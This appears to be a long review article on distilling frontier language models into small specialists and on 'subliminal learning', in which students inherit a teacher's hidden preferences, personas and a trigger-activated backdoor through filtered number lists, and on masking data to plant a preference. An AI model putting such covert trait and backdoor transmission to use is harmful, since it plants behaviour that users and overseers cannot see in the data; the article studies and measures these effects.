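# Distilling frontier models into small specialists: what the student loses and what it inherits

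## How distillation works and what would make a specialist bounded

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually large and expensive to run, and the student is small and cheap. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, named the method and tried it on handwritten digits and speech. Developers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, often to produce a student for one kind of work, such as finding flaws in software or extracting clinical details from medical notes. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes distillation as a dominant low-cost route to such specialised ability.

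A student trained on one subject may still have abilities outside it, depending on what it copies from the teacher and what it could already do before distillation.

### What the student copies

A language model works through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A function called the softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

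$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

T is the temperature, normally 1, and raising it flattens the distribution. Suppose there are three candidate tokens, with logits 4, 2 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At T = 2, dividing the logits by 2 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order stays the same, but the third token's probability, which was negligible, is now large enough to influence training.

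The wrong answers are useful because their ranking holds a lot of what the teacher has learned. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, an image classifier will almost never mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still far more likely to do that than to mistake the car for a carrot. The label "BMW" doesn't include these relative likelihoods.

To make the student match the whole distribution, developers minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q:

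$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This is zero when the two agree, and it grows when the student gives little probability to tokens that the teacher favours. For language models the loss adds up or averages this quantity over every position in the text, as in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026). Where the correct answer y is known, developers can mix in ordinary training on it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the combined loss, here with λ for the mixing weight:

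$$L = \lambda\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)} \,\|\, q^{(T)}\big) + (1-\lambda)\, \mathrm{CE}\big(y, q^{(1)}\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to y. The T² factor compensates for softening the distributions, which shrinks their gradients (the values used to adjust the weights during training) by about the same factor. Without this correction, a higher temperature would greatly weaken the teacher's influence.

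In the three-token example, the KL term penalizes a difference that cross-entropy misses. A student with logits 4, 0 and 2 agrees with the teacher on the best answer, with the same confidence, but ranks the two wrong answers in the opposite order. If the first token is correct, this student's cross-entropy loss is 0.14, the same as for a perfect copy of the teacher. The KL divergence is zero for the perfect copy but 0.20 for this student at T = 1. At T = 2 it is 0.15, or 0.62 after multiplying by T². Doubling the temperature therefore roughly triples the penalty for ranking the wrong answers in the wrong order.

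In digit-recognition experiments by Hinton and colleagues, a large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened outputs, it made 74.

The researchers then removed every image of a 3 from the student's training data. The student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on its 1,010 threes, mostly because its built-in bias for the class "3" was too low. When the researchers raised that bias by 3.5, the student classified 98.6% of the threes correctly. Another student, trained only on 7s and 8s, had an error rate of 13.2% across the test set after a similar correction. The students learned about the missing digits from the teacher's probabilities, since an 8 that looks a little like a 3 gets a small probability of being a 3. Training on a narrow set of digits therefore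 did not limit the students to those digits, but these were small image networks, and the results should not be used to predict what a language model will do.

### Learning from text alone

Most language-model students are trained without the teacher's probabilities. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* notes that companies selling access to frontier models, the most capable ones available, mostly do not expose the logits. Their customers get text instead, and according to *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), most recent distillation of language models uses text written by the teacher.

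When the student sees only the token the teacher picked, the target becomes a probability of 1 for that token and 0 for every other token, and the KL divergence reduces to cross-entropy (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). The training is then ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means further training of a model on example prompts and responses, and it counts as distillation only because the teacher wrote the responses.

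Each example now gives the student much less information, but the samples still reflect the teacher's finer preferences. If the teacher above answers the same prompt a thousand times at T = 1, it will pick the first token about 867 times, the second about 117 times and the third about 16 times. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from an AI company, explains that sampled text is an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, and that training on it has the same objective as training on the full distribution. The student can still learn the ranking of the wrong answers, but more slowly and with noise. It could also learn any small tendency in the teacher's writing, including tendencies that no reader of the text would notice.

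In another variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores every token. This addresses a problem with the usual recipe, where the student trains on finished text from the teacher but in use has to continue its own text, mistakes included, which may be unlike anything in its training. Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to raise an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 60% to 70%, with an estimated ninth to thirtieth of the computation needed to reach 70% by training on more teacher-written text. The company describes the objective as pushing the student towards the teacher's behaviour in every state the student gets into.

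None of these losses has a term for the domain. They reward the student for matching whatever the teacher does on the training prompts, including its skill, tone and habits. These may transfer unevenly. Van Duijn and colleagues cite work by Gudibande and others in which students matched a teacher's style but lagged behind on factual accuracy. An attempt to copy only the teacher's competence might well copy its manner instead.

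### Where the student starts

Training starts from a set of weights, called the initialisation, which are the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour. These weights can be random, in which case everything the student can do comes from the distillation data, or they can come from a base model, which has already been trained on an enormous body of general text.

In practice, a specialist nearly always starts from a base model. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that, with a few exceptions, today's domain-specific models are typically general models with some fine-tuning. As early as 2015, Hinton and colleagues built specialist image networks, each for a cluster of easily confused categories. They started each one from a generalist's weights, so training took a few days instead of many weeks.

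*Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example, Cisco's Antares family of security models. Given a class of weakness and a code repository, an Antares model searches for the files that contain the flaw. The three models have 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and start from IBM's general-purpose Granite 4.0 models. The developers fine-tuned them mostly on text from a larger teacher, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for finding the right files. On a test of general function calling, unrelated to security, their overall scores stayed broadly comparable to those of the Granite models. The developers had deliberately included text to preserve general reasoning and instruction following, which made up about 13% of the fine-tuning text. People who build specialists often want to keep this breadth because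 it makes the specialist better at its job.

How much of the base survives depends partly on the method of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W₀ the result is

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

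Here B is a tall, thin matrix with r columns, A is a short, wide one with r rows, and r is the rank. The constant α scales the addition. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts all 16.8 million entries, while LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many. Since B starts at zero, the student begins as an exact copy of the base model.

Training with LoRA sacrifices little performance on the target task. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets and falls behind only when the data exceeds the capacity of the added matrices.

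What it does to everything else is another matter. Hu and colleagues point out that one can subtract BA and recover W₀, which they offer as a convenience for switching between tasks. For a would-be bounded specialist this is awkward, to put it mildly: anyone who has the adapter can take it off and hold the complete generalist. (With a public base such as Granite, of course, anyone can download the generalist anyway.)

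LoRA, the method most people can afford, disturbs old abilities less than full fine-tuning does, even with the adapter left on. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT-base, a small, older language model, on several tasks one after another. Average forgetting of the earlier tasks was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, although the LoRA models also ended with lower average accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%. LoRA also disturbs unwanted behaviour less. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that backdoors, which are hidden responses set off by a particular trigger, often survive LoRA training on a new task, while full fine-tuning tends to overwrite more of them.

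### Why people want specialists

The most obvious reason to use a small specialist is cost. Antares-3B completed a benchmark of 500 search tasks in about 15 minutes on one processor, for less than a dollar. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a far larger model, scored about the same but took around five hours and cost 141 dollars. That difference matters to a security team that wants to rescan its code after every change. The team can also run a small model inside its own network, so proprietary code stays there.

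Michaud and colleagues also give safety reasons for preferring narrow systems. A narrow system may have fewer dangerous abilities, such as helping with chemical or biological weapons. Its internal workings may be easier to understand, and its properties easier to verify. More speculatively, they suggest that acting autonomously in the world takes a wide range of skills, so an ecosystem of narrow tools would carry less risk of people losing control.

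These reasons all apply to defensive security work. Defenders would like a strong flaw-finder that they can run cheaply and share widely without sharing a general-purpose frontier model. However, narrowing a model does not remove the danger within its domain, because attackers can also use it to find flaws. Vijay and colleagues call Antares dual-use. They released the two smaller models with a ban on offensive use and kept the best one in-house.

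The cost argument for specialists holds even if they turn out not to be narrow, since a cheap student is still cheap if it has hidden knowledge of chemistry. The safety arguments would fail in that case, because they assume that a student taught one job is limited to that job.

### Two senses of "bounded"

That claim treats two different bounds as one. A capability bound means the student cannot do things outside its domain, even after a little further training. A dispositional bound means the student does not share the teacher's behavioural tendencies, or traits, beyond those it was meant to learn. A trait might be a favourite animal or a habit of deleting files.

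A low score on an exam in another subject is weak evidence that the student lacks capability in that subject. The digit student that trained only on 7s and 8s got 47.3% of the test set wrong, but only 13.2% after the researchers lowered its biases for those two digits. Similarly, a language model that retains its chemistry knowledge can fail a chemistry exam because its training has left it answering everything in the format of a security report.

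In a relearning test, researchers briefly train the student on an ability it seems to lack and measure how fast the ability returns. Michaud and colleagues used this approach on small networks after removing some of their neurons. They trained the networks for 1,000 more steps, too few to learn the task from scratch, so any recovery had to come from parts of the network that still supported the task. They often found that some of these parts had survived. For a specialist whose weights are public, the test also represents a realistic threat, because a determined user would try a little further training.

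The difficulty is choosing a comparison model. The student has to relearn the ability faster than a model that never had it, and such a model is hard to find because every convenient base model was trained on a large part of the internet. The comparison model also has to be about as competent in general as the student. Otherwise, the student might recover faster only because it learns most subjects quickly.

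Dispositions need to be tested with tasks that several different actions would complete, because exams with right answers reveal little about them. For example, a software-security student asked to "deal with" a vulnerable function that nobody seems to use could patch it, report it or delete it. The test should measure how often the student chooses each action over many such tasks.

The raw rate of a behaviour in the student isn't enough to show that it came from the teacher, because the base model may already have behaved that way, or training on any narrow dataset may have shifted its behaviour arbitrarily. A control student helps separate these effects. It starts from the same base model and goes through the same distillation, but its teacher lacks the trait. If the student deletes the function in 40% of cases and the control student does so in 10%, the 30-point difference came from the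 teacher.

Comparing the specialist with a control student measures what the specialist inherited through distillation. Both students also carry whatever habits the base model had. If the base model already shared the teacher's habit of deleting functions, both students will behave alike and the difference will be near zero, even though the specialist still deletes functions. To know whether the specialist is safe to use, one also needs the raw rate at which it does this.

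A test can also miss an inherited trait because of the conditions it is run under. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied students that pick up a teacher's favourite animal from lists of numbers. The preference generally disappeared when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the head of a conversation) differed from the one used in training, so a tester who used a different prompt would usually have missed it.

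Suppose a security student does badly in chemistry, law and Spanish, and brief retraining doesn't restore those abilities. It has passed the capability test, but that test doesn't show whether it deletes functions it should report, since deleting is part of its job and takes no chemistry. A student can also behave exactly like its control on every ambiguous task and still have all of its base model's general knowledge, available to anyone who asks. The two tests use different prompts and different comparison models, and they measure separately what the student can do and what it tends to do with the abilities it has.

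## Animal preferences passed on through number sequences

The simplest evidence that a student can pick up a trait nobody meant to teach comes from an experiment with favourite animals and lists of numbers. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. They used the term subliminal learning for a student acquiring a teacher's trait from data with no apparent connection to that trait. Other groups have since rerun the experiment on open models, and they disagree about when the effect occurs. This matters for specialists because people use some of the disputed training settings to make them cheaply.

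### From number lists to a favourite animal

The teacher is an ordinary chat model with an extra system prompt. In their version of the prompt, Nief and colleagues told the model that it loves cats, thinks about them all the time and should fill its answers with that love. The experimenters then give the teacher an unrelated task. In an example from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), a teacher prompted to love owls receives the numbers 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, with a request for up to ten more of at most three digits each and no commentary. It continues with 654, 823, 571, 298, 436 and so on.

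A filter then discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) added a second filter, instructing another model to flag possible allusions to cats, such as a 9, for a cat's nine lives, or the sequence 99 97 116, which spells "cat" in ASCII.

The student starts from the same model as the teacher, without the system prompt about cats, and trains on about 10,000 of the remaining requests and replies. The experimenters then ask the student for its favourite animal in fifty differently worded questions and sample many answers to each.

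Blank and colleagues found that the share of answers naming cats from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, rose from 2.0% before training to an average of 67.7% after it over six runs. The preference can also appear outside one-word answers. Feng and colleagues counted how often students mentioned the animal in short stories and in answers to everyday questions. Many of their students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal but kept mentioning the teacher's animal in other answers, so asking only the direct question would have missed most of the effect.

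Animal preferences are convenient to test because animal names are easy to count. Broader personas can also pass through number sequences. Blank and colleagues prompted a teacher to act as a pirate and trained a student on number sequences it generated. When asked to describe itself, the student responded as the rum-swilling captain of the Black Pearl. The team also transmitted a cat preference through computer code and a tiger preference through paraphrases of ordinary instructions.

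This is a small-scale example of domain distillation. The student trains on one narrow task, continuing lists of numbers, and picks up a preference unrelated to that task. Someone reading the training data would not see any sign of it.

### The system prompt has to match

According to Nief and colleagues, Cloud's group found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in the open model Qwen2.5-7B they found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. The original results on open models were inconsistent partly because the effect depends on the text around the question.

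Qwen2.5-7B has a default system prompt, which states that the model is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud, and a helpful assistant. Nief and colleagues trained students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher under this prompt, under a version naming ChatGPT and OpenAI instead, and under an empty prompt. They then tested each student under all three. The original model named wolves 8.9% of the time. At LoRA rank 32, the students named them at these rates:

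| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

Both large numbers come from matching prompts. The 12.9% in the top row is above 8.9%, but it more likely reflects how often Qwen names wolves whenever the system prompt is empty than any transfer of the wolf preference. The student trained with the ChatGPT prompt scored almost the same under an empty prompt, and the rate hardly changed with LoRA rank.

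Matching prompts don't guarantee transfer either. With the ChatGPT prompt in both training and testing, wolves reached 97.9% at the best rank, but owls never got above 1.5%.

To find which part of the computation was responsible, Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA adapter on and off at individual tokens. Most of the preference remained when the adapter was active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and very little remained when it was active everywhere except that word. The student had apparently tied the preference to text that appeared in every training example. When they trained with an empty system prompt, the effect moved to the formatting tokens that mark the start of a conversation turn, and when they removed those as well, it disappeared.

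The effect can still matter in practice, because a company that trains a specialist under one system prompt and then sells it with the same prompt recreates the matching condition every time a customer uses it. The dependence on matching prompts may also be particular to chat models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer in versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of research models, that had no chat training.

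### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning happens only because of LoRA. They found that transfer rose and then fell as they increased the LoRA rank. For wolves, the rate was 9.1% at rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32 (the figure in the table), and 10.3% at rank 512. The rate for cats peaked at rank 8. They found no transfer under full fine-tuning, and neither did Blank and colleagues, who tested three models.

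The inverted U came from the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. Nief and colleagues used the same rate at every rank, but low-rank adapters of this kind need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues reproduced the comparison and tuned the rate separately for each rank, the left side of the U disappeared, and transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256.

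They then showed that full fine-tuning passes on the preference too, if the student sees enough different examples. These are some of their results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Student | Teacher's animal | Different examples | Answers naming the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | Cat | 10,000 | 62% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | Cat | 10,000 | 0% |
| LoRA, rank 128, with weight penalty | Cat | 10,000 | 78% |
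| LoRA, rank 1 | Cat | 25,800 | 87% |
| Full fine-tuning | Cat | 25,800 | 3% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | Owl | 250,000 | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning | Owl | 1,000,000 | 86% |

The weight penalty in the third row discourages large changes to the adapter, which keeps the student closer to the original model. It increased the transfer of the animal preference, although one would expect it to protect against such side effects. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can fit the teacher's numbers either by memorising the particular lists, which takes a lot of capacity, or by making one simple change that reproduces the teacher's general leaning, including the animal preference. Anything that makes memorising harder, such as a low rank, a penalty or a larger dataset, would then favour the simple change. Repeating the same 10,000 examples forty times was much less effective at passing on the preference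 than using new examples.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. AI agents running their own experiments found that a high-rank adapter transferred a cat preference better when it was applied to only the first half of the layers than when it was applied to all of them. The pattern held for all five traits in a follow-up.

Tang and colleagues also found transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a very small model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that fully fine-tuned cat students of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, still generated cats more often than the original model did. Large LoRA ranks made little difference in the same experiments. Training on 100,000 sequences multiplied the probability of the teacher's trait as an answer by about 48 at rank 8 and about 31 at rank 256. Feng and colleagues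 also repeated an experiment by Morgulis and Hewitt, who gave the teacher its preference by altering its internal activations instead of its prompt. In the repeated experiment, 10,000 examples were enough for full fine-tuning to pass the preference on.

So the effect does not require LoRA, but LoRA makes it much stronger when data is limited. This matters because LoRA is the usual way to make a specialist on a small budget, and Nief and colleagues note that it is common in commercial fine-tuning services. Even if the effect did require LoRA, most low-budget specialists could still be affected.

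These percentages are closer to a worst case than to an average. Feng and colleagues reported each student at the learning rate that gave the most transfer, excluding students whose answers had become incoherent. A developer would normally pick the rate at which the student best predicts held-out examples of the teacher's text. When the researchers did that, cat and dolphin preferences still transferred at low ranks, but owl and dog preferences transferred little at any rank. Whether a specialist picks up a trait may therefore depend on a learning rate that its developer chose for unrelated reasons.

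Preferences are also very simple traits. Feng and colleagues repeated two experiments by Dubiński and colleagues on more complicated traits. In the first, a teacher had learned to count letters in strings of words and got 93% of the questions right, compared with 10% for the original model. Students trained on its answers to 11,000 ordinary instructions, none of which involved counting, became better at counting than control students. Fully fine-tuned students gained about half as much as LoRA students. Because counting is an ability rather than a preference, subliminal learning can also be relevant to the capability bound.

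In the second experiment, the teacher had a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. LoRA students acquired the backdoor from number sequences, most strongly at ranks 3 to 8. Full fine-tuning didn't transfer it at any learning rate tested. The rule that the lowest rank transfers best may therefore apply only to traits simple enough to fit in a rank-1 change.

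### A direction inside the model

Blank and colleagues use steering vectors to give the most developed account of how meaningless numbers can pass on a trait. For each token it processes, a language model holds a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A steering vector is a direction in that space that shifts the model's behaviour towards some trait when added to the residual stream, without changing the model's weights.

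The account compares two such vectors. Let h(s, x) be the residual stream of a model given the system prompt s and the number request x, read at the point where the model is about to reply. Averaging over many requests gives

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{original}}(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

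The teacher vector measures how the sentence "you love cats" in the prompt changes the model's internal state when the weights are fixed, and the student vector measures how training on the numbers changes it when the prompt is fixed. If the account is right, the two vectors should point in the same direction. Blank and colleagues tracked the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine rose steadily as the student trained on the teacher's numbers, but stayed at about 0.1 for a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt.

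Two vectors could line up without having anything to do with the behaviour, so the researchers also intervened on each of them.

They first removed the teacher vector from the teacher's activations while it generated numbers, leaving the cat prompt in place. Students trained on those numbers showed almost no cat preference, so the vector is largely necessary. Then they dropped the cat prompt and added the vector to the original model. Students trained on these numbers acquired the preference, so the vector is also largely sufficient.

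The results for the student vector were less clear. Adding it to the original model, with no training, made the model name cats much more often. Resetting the trained student's activations along that direction to the original model's values removed more than half of the preference. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that steering vectors do not fully explain the effect.

This account explains how a preference for cats can survive filtering. The cat vector makes "cat" a more likely answer to a question about animals. It also slightly changes the probabilities of the next digit in a list, in ways that mean nothing to a human and depend on that particular model's weights. The filter removes everything related to cats but leaves the altered digits. A student can learn to predict those digits by acquiring the vector, which also makes it more likely to answer "cat".

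Adding the teacher vector helps the original model predict the cat teacher's numbers. Blank and colleagues measured the model's average loss per token on these numbers, where lower is better. The loss was 0.727 without help and 0.682 with the vector added at a single token position. This was about a third of the reduction from giving the model the actual cat prompt.

Even when the researchers steered a teacher with a random, meaningless direction, the student still learned the direction, though no recognisable trait came with it. They call the general process steering vector distillation, and subliminal learning is the special case in which the vector has a meaning. They saw a weaker and less consistent version of this process under full fine-tuning, even though the animal preferences didn't transfer that way in their experiments.

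### Which traits transfer, and what the optimiser does

If the student is learning a vector, a trait should transfer only when its vector can steer the model. Blank and colleagues tested this on 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B. For each animal, they measured how often the model named it when steered with its vector and how often a trained student named it. The correlation between the two rates was 0.75. Steering never made the model name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of those preferences transferred.

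This would be a useful screening test, since steering a model takes far less compute than training a student, but a failed steering test can't rule out transfer. Feng and colleagues later got strong transfer for rabbits and frogs in the same model, using a rank-1 adapter and a carefully tuned learning rate. Tang and colleagues found a similar correlation in Pythia, but it disappeared once they accounted for how strongly each teacher expressed its preference. At least in that model, steering added little to what they could learn by asking the teacher for its favourite animal.

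Even asking the teacher about its preference does not always show how much of it the student will inherit. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues trained teachers on synthetic documents to prefer bears. Writing the statements about bears in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference, but less of it reached the student.

Blank and colleagues also claimed that transfer needs an adaptive optimiser. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the usual choice for language models, is adaptive because it divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradients.

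Suppose one weight has a gradient that jumps between 100 and −100 from one batch to the next, while another has a steady gradient of 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.001, SGD moves the first weight back and forth by 0.1 and the second by 0.0001 per step. A higher learning rate would move the second weight faster, but the swings in the first might wreck the model. Adam moves both by similar amounts, so the second makes meaningful progress.

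According to Blank and colleagues, the push towards the teacher vector is small but consistent, and under SGD a few LoRA weights with huge gradients dominate the updates instead. Their SGD students reached a similarly low training loss but had no cat preference. When they gave SGD a separate step size for each weight, copied from an Adam run, the preference came back.

Other groups do get transfer with plain SGD. Nief and colleagues found it worked about as well as Adam, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce this in the same setting. Experiments by Feng and colleagues suggest why results differ. With SGD and a much larger learning rate, a rank-8 student acquired the preference from 100,000 different examples, but not from 10,000 examples repeated for the same number of steps. With Adam, the student did acquire it from the repeated examples. Like LoRA, Adam seems to make transfer easier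 without being essential.

### Earlier explanations based on tokens

One of two earlier explanations based on the numbers themselves is token entanglement, which Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025. A language model has to produce scores for many thousands of tokens from an internal state with far fewer dimensions, so it can't set every score independently. Raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of some unrelated tokens, such as "087". On this theory, a teacher that favours owls writes "087" slightly more often than it otherwise would, and a student that learns to do the same ends up favouring owls.

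The idea has not held up well as a full explanation. Blank and colleagues note that when Schrodi and colleagues removed the entangled tokens from the training data, the preference still transferred. If training had simply made the word "cat" more probable everywhere, we would also expect students to answer "cat" when asked for their least favourite animal, but Blank and colleagues report that theirs never do.

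Schrodi and colleagues attributed the transfer instead to divergence tokens, which occur at the few positions in a sequence where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different next tokens. At most positions, a teacher that prefers cats and one that prefers owls would write the same digit, so those positions carry no information about the teacher's favourite. Masking the divergence tokens (leaving them out of the loss) eliminated the transfer.

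*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) also supports this, using a method that estimates which training tokens most influence a behaviour. For most animals, these were largely the divergence tokens, though the match was weaker in OLMo. Training on influential tokens that weren't divergence tokens did not restore the preference.

The divergence-token explanation is compatible with the steering-vector one, since the first covers where the signal is in the data and the second covers what the student does with it. A small shift in the teacher's activations will change the digit mainly where two digits were almost equally likely, and those are the places where teachers with different prompts produce different digits.

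*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared the explanations by how well they predict transfer between pairs of traits. Across twelve settings, the effect of steering with the teacher's vector correlated with actual transfer at 0.35 to 0.81. The correlations for three measures based on entangled tokens ranged from −0.13 to 0.44. These measures did somewhat better when each item in the list was a single token, whereas in Qwen2.5 even a two-digit number takes two tokens.

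How much the order of the numbers matters seems to depend on the model. Tang and colleagues replaced all the numbers in their training data with random draws that matched only how often the biased teacher used each number. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier groups lost most of the effect when they scrambled the numbers from larger chat models. The preference is therefore carried mostly by a slight excess of certain numbers in some models and mostly by the order of the numbers in others.

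### Students built on a different model

Under the steering account, transfer should be weak when the teacher and the student have different base models. Both may have a cat vector, but its effect on digits is an incidental result of each model's training. A Qwen student can reproduce a Qwen teacher's unusual digits by moving towards its own cat vector, but learning the same digits would not move an OLMo student towards its cat vector.

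Blank and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers from OLMo teachers, and OLMo students on numbers from Qwen teachers, and found negligible transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers. Transfer was also negligible between Qwen models of different sizes. Numbers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen teacher raised the cat rate by 65.7 percentage points in a student of the same model, but the change ranged from −3.7 to +0.7 points in Qwen students with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters.

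With more data, a small effect appears between model families. Feng and colleagues trained a student from Meta's Llama family on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. Before training, the student never named cats in 1,000 answers. Afterward, it named them in a few percent of answers, compared with 57% to 80% for Qwen students trained on the same data.

Tang and colleagues made the most careful comparison, because Pythia comes in versions that differ only in their initial random weights or in the order of their training data. They ran thousands of students and counted how many had a stronger preference than every control student. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% did, and among those the typical gain in the animal's probability was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different initial weights and data order, 19% did, with a typical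 gain of 0.8 points. That is well above chance, so a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary, but for most purposes 0.8 points is close to nothing. (Some of the stronger results between different models also came after long training that had damaged the student's general language ability.)

This should reduce the risk for many specialists, including Cisco's Antares models. They have a different base model from their teacher, so number sequences should transfer traits between them only weakly. The risk is higher when a developer fine-tunes a copy of a model on text from another copy of the same model. Ordinary prose may also pass traits between model families more easily than numbers do, a possibility examined in the experiments with Gemini.

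The results differ when the student has access to the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores every possible next token in the student's own text. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. The text never mentioned bears, but the teacher's scores included the word "bear" as a possible next token, and the student could learn from that directly. In one test on two sizes of Pythia, removing animal names from the scores left almost no transfer from the smaller model to the larger. Much of this transfer is therefore probably ordinary learning from a signal that is visible in the scores, though someone who inspects only the text would miss it.

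### Teaching emerald and getting green

A student may also end up with a trait close to the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong prompted teachers to favour one of 30 colours, cities or animals, and measured how training on the teacher's output changed the student's probability of giving each of the 30 answers. For a teacher's trait z and a possible answer z′, they define transfer as the average gain in log-probability over a set of questions q:

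$$SL(z, z') = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{student}}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{original}}(z' \mid q)}\right]$$

A gain of 1 means the probability has grown by a factor of about 2.7. Most earlier experiments covered only the case where z and z′ are the same. In 75.3% of Zhao and Zhong's 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. For example, an emerald teacher could raise "green" more than "emerald". In just over half of all cases, an answer from the same group of related traits gained more than the teacher's trait.

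When the teacher favoured vermilion, the student's probabilities for red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion all rose together during the first 50 training steps. After that, red and scarlet rose more than the other two. By the end, red had gained 10.9 on this scale compared with a control student, while vermilion had gained only 0.16. A tester who checked only for vermilion would have concluded that the student had picked up almost nothing.

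All of these students shared a base model with their teacher, and it is unusually obvious which colours are similar. Still, assuming that behavioural traits work differently would be risky. If a teacher tends to take one kind of drastic shortcut, tests of its student should probably cover related shortcuts too.

### A preference with no teacher

In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (November 2026), Long and Paulo produced similar preferences without a biased teacher. Their training data consisted of lists of numbers from an ordinary random number generator, with every value from 0 to 999 equally likely.

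They first trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on all the lists. Then they used its gradients to estimate, for each number, whether training on it would push the model towards or away from answering "elephant" when asked for its favourite animal. Finally, they started again from the original model and trained it on the same lists, but left the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest away from that answer out of the loss.

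The original model named elephants 17% of the time, compared with 80% for the new student. When the researchers instead masked the numbers that pushed hardest towards elephants, the rate fell to almost zero, and masking numbers at random made hardly any difference. Masking half of the numbers raised the rate to 92%. Results for other animals were less even. The rate for cats rose from 2% to 54%, while the rates for snakes and orangutans stayed below 10%.

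Plausibly, any list of random numbers contains many tiny pushes in every direction that normally cancel out, and removing those on one side lets the rest add up. Masking successive tenths of the ranking changed the elephant rate gradually, so the effect did not depend on a handful of special numbers. The useful numbers differed between models, and even between versions of one model trained from different random starting points, as expected under the steering account. Long and Paulo describe their work as a preliminary note and say they are unsure why the method works.

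It is hard to call the elephant student's preference inherited, because no model in the process had a particular liking for elephants. The preference came from Long and Paulo's choice of elephants as the target, which entered the data through the ranking. Feng and colleagues study a related way of selecting data, called logit-linear selection. It takes an existing dataset of preferred and rejected answers and keeps the pairs that a model would favour more strongly if it had a prompt about loving owls. Training on these pairs can give a student the owl preference, although nobody with that preference wrote them.

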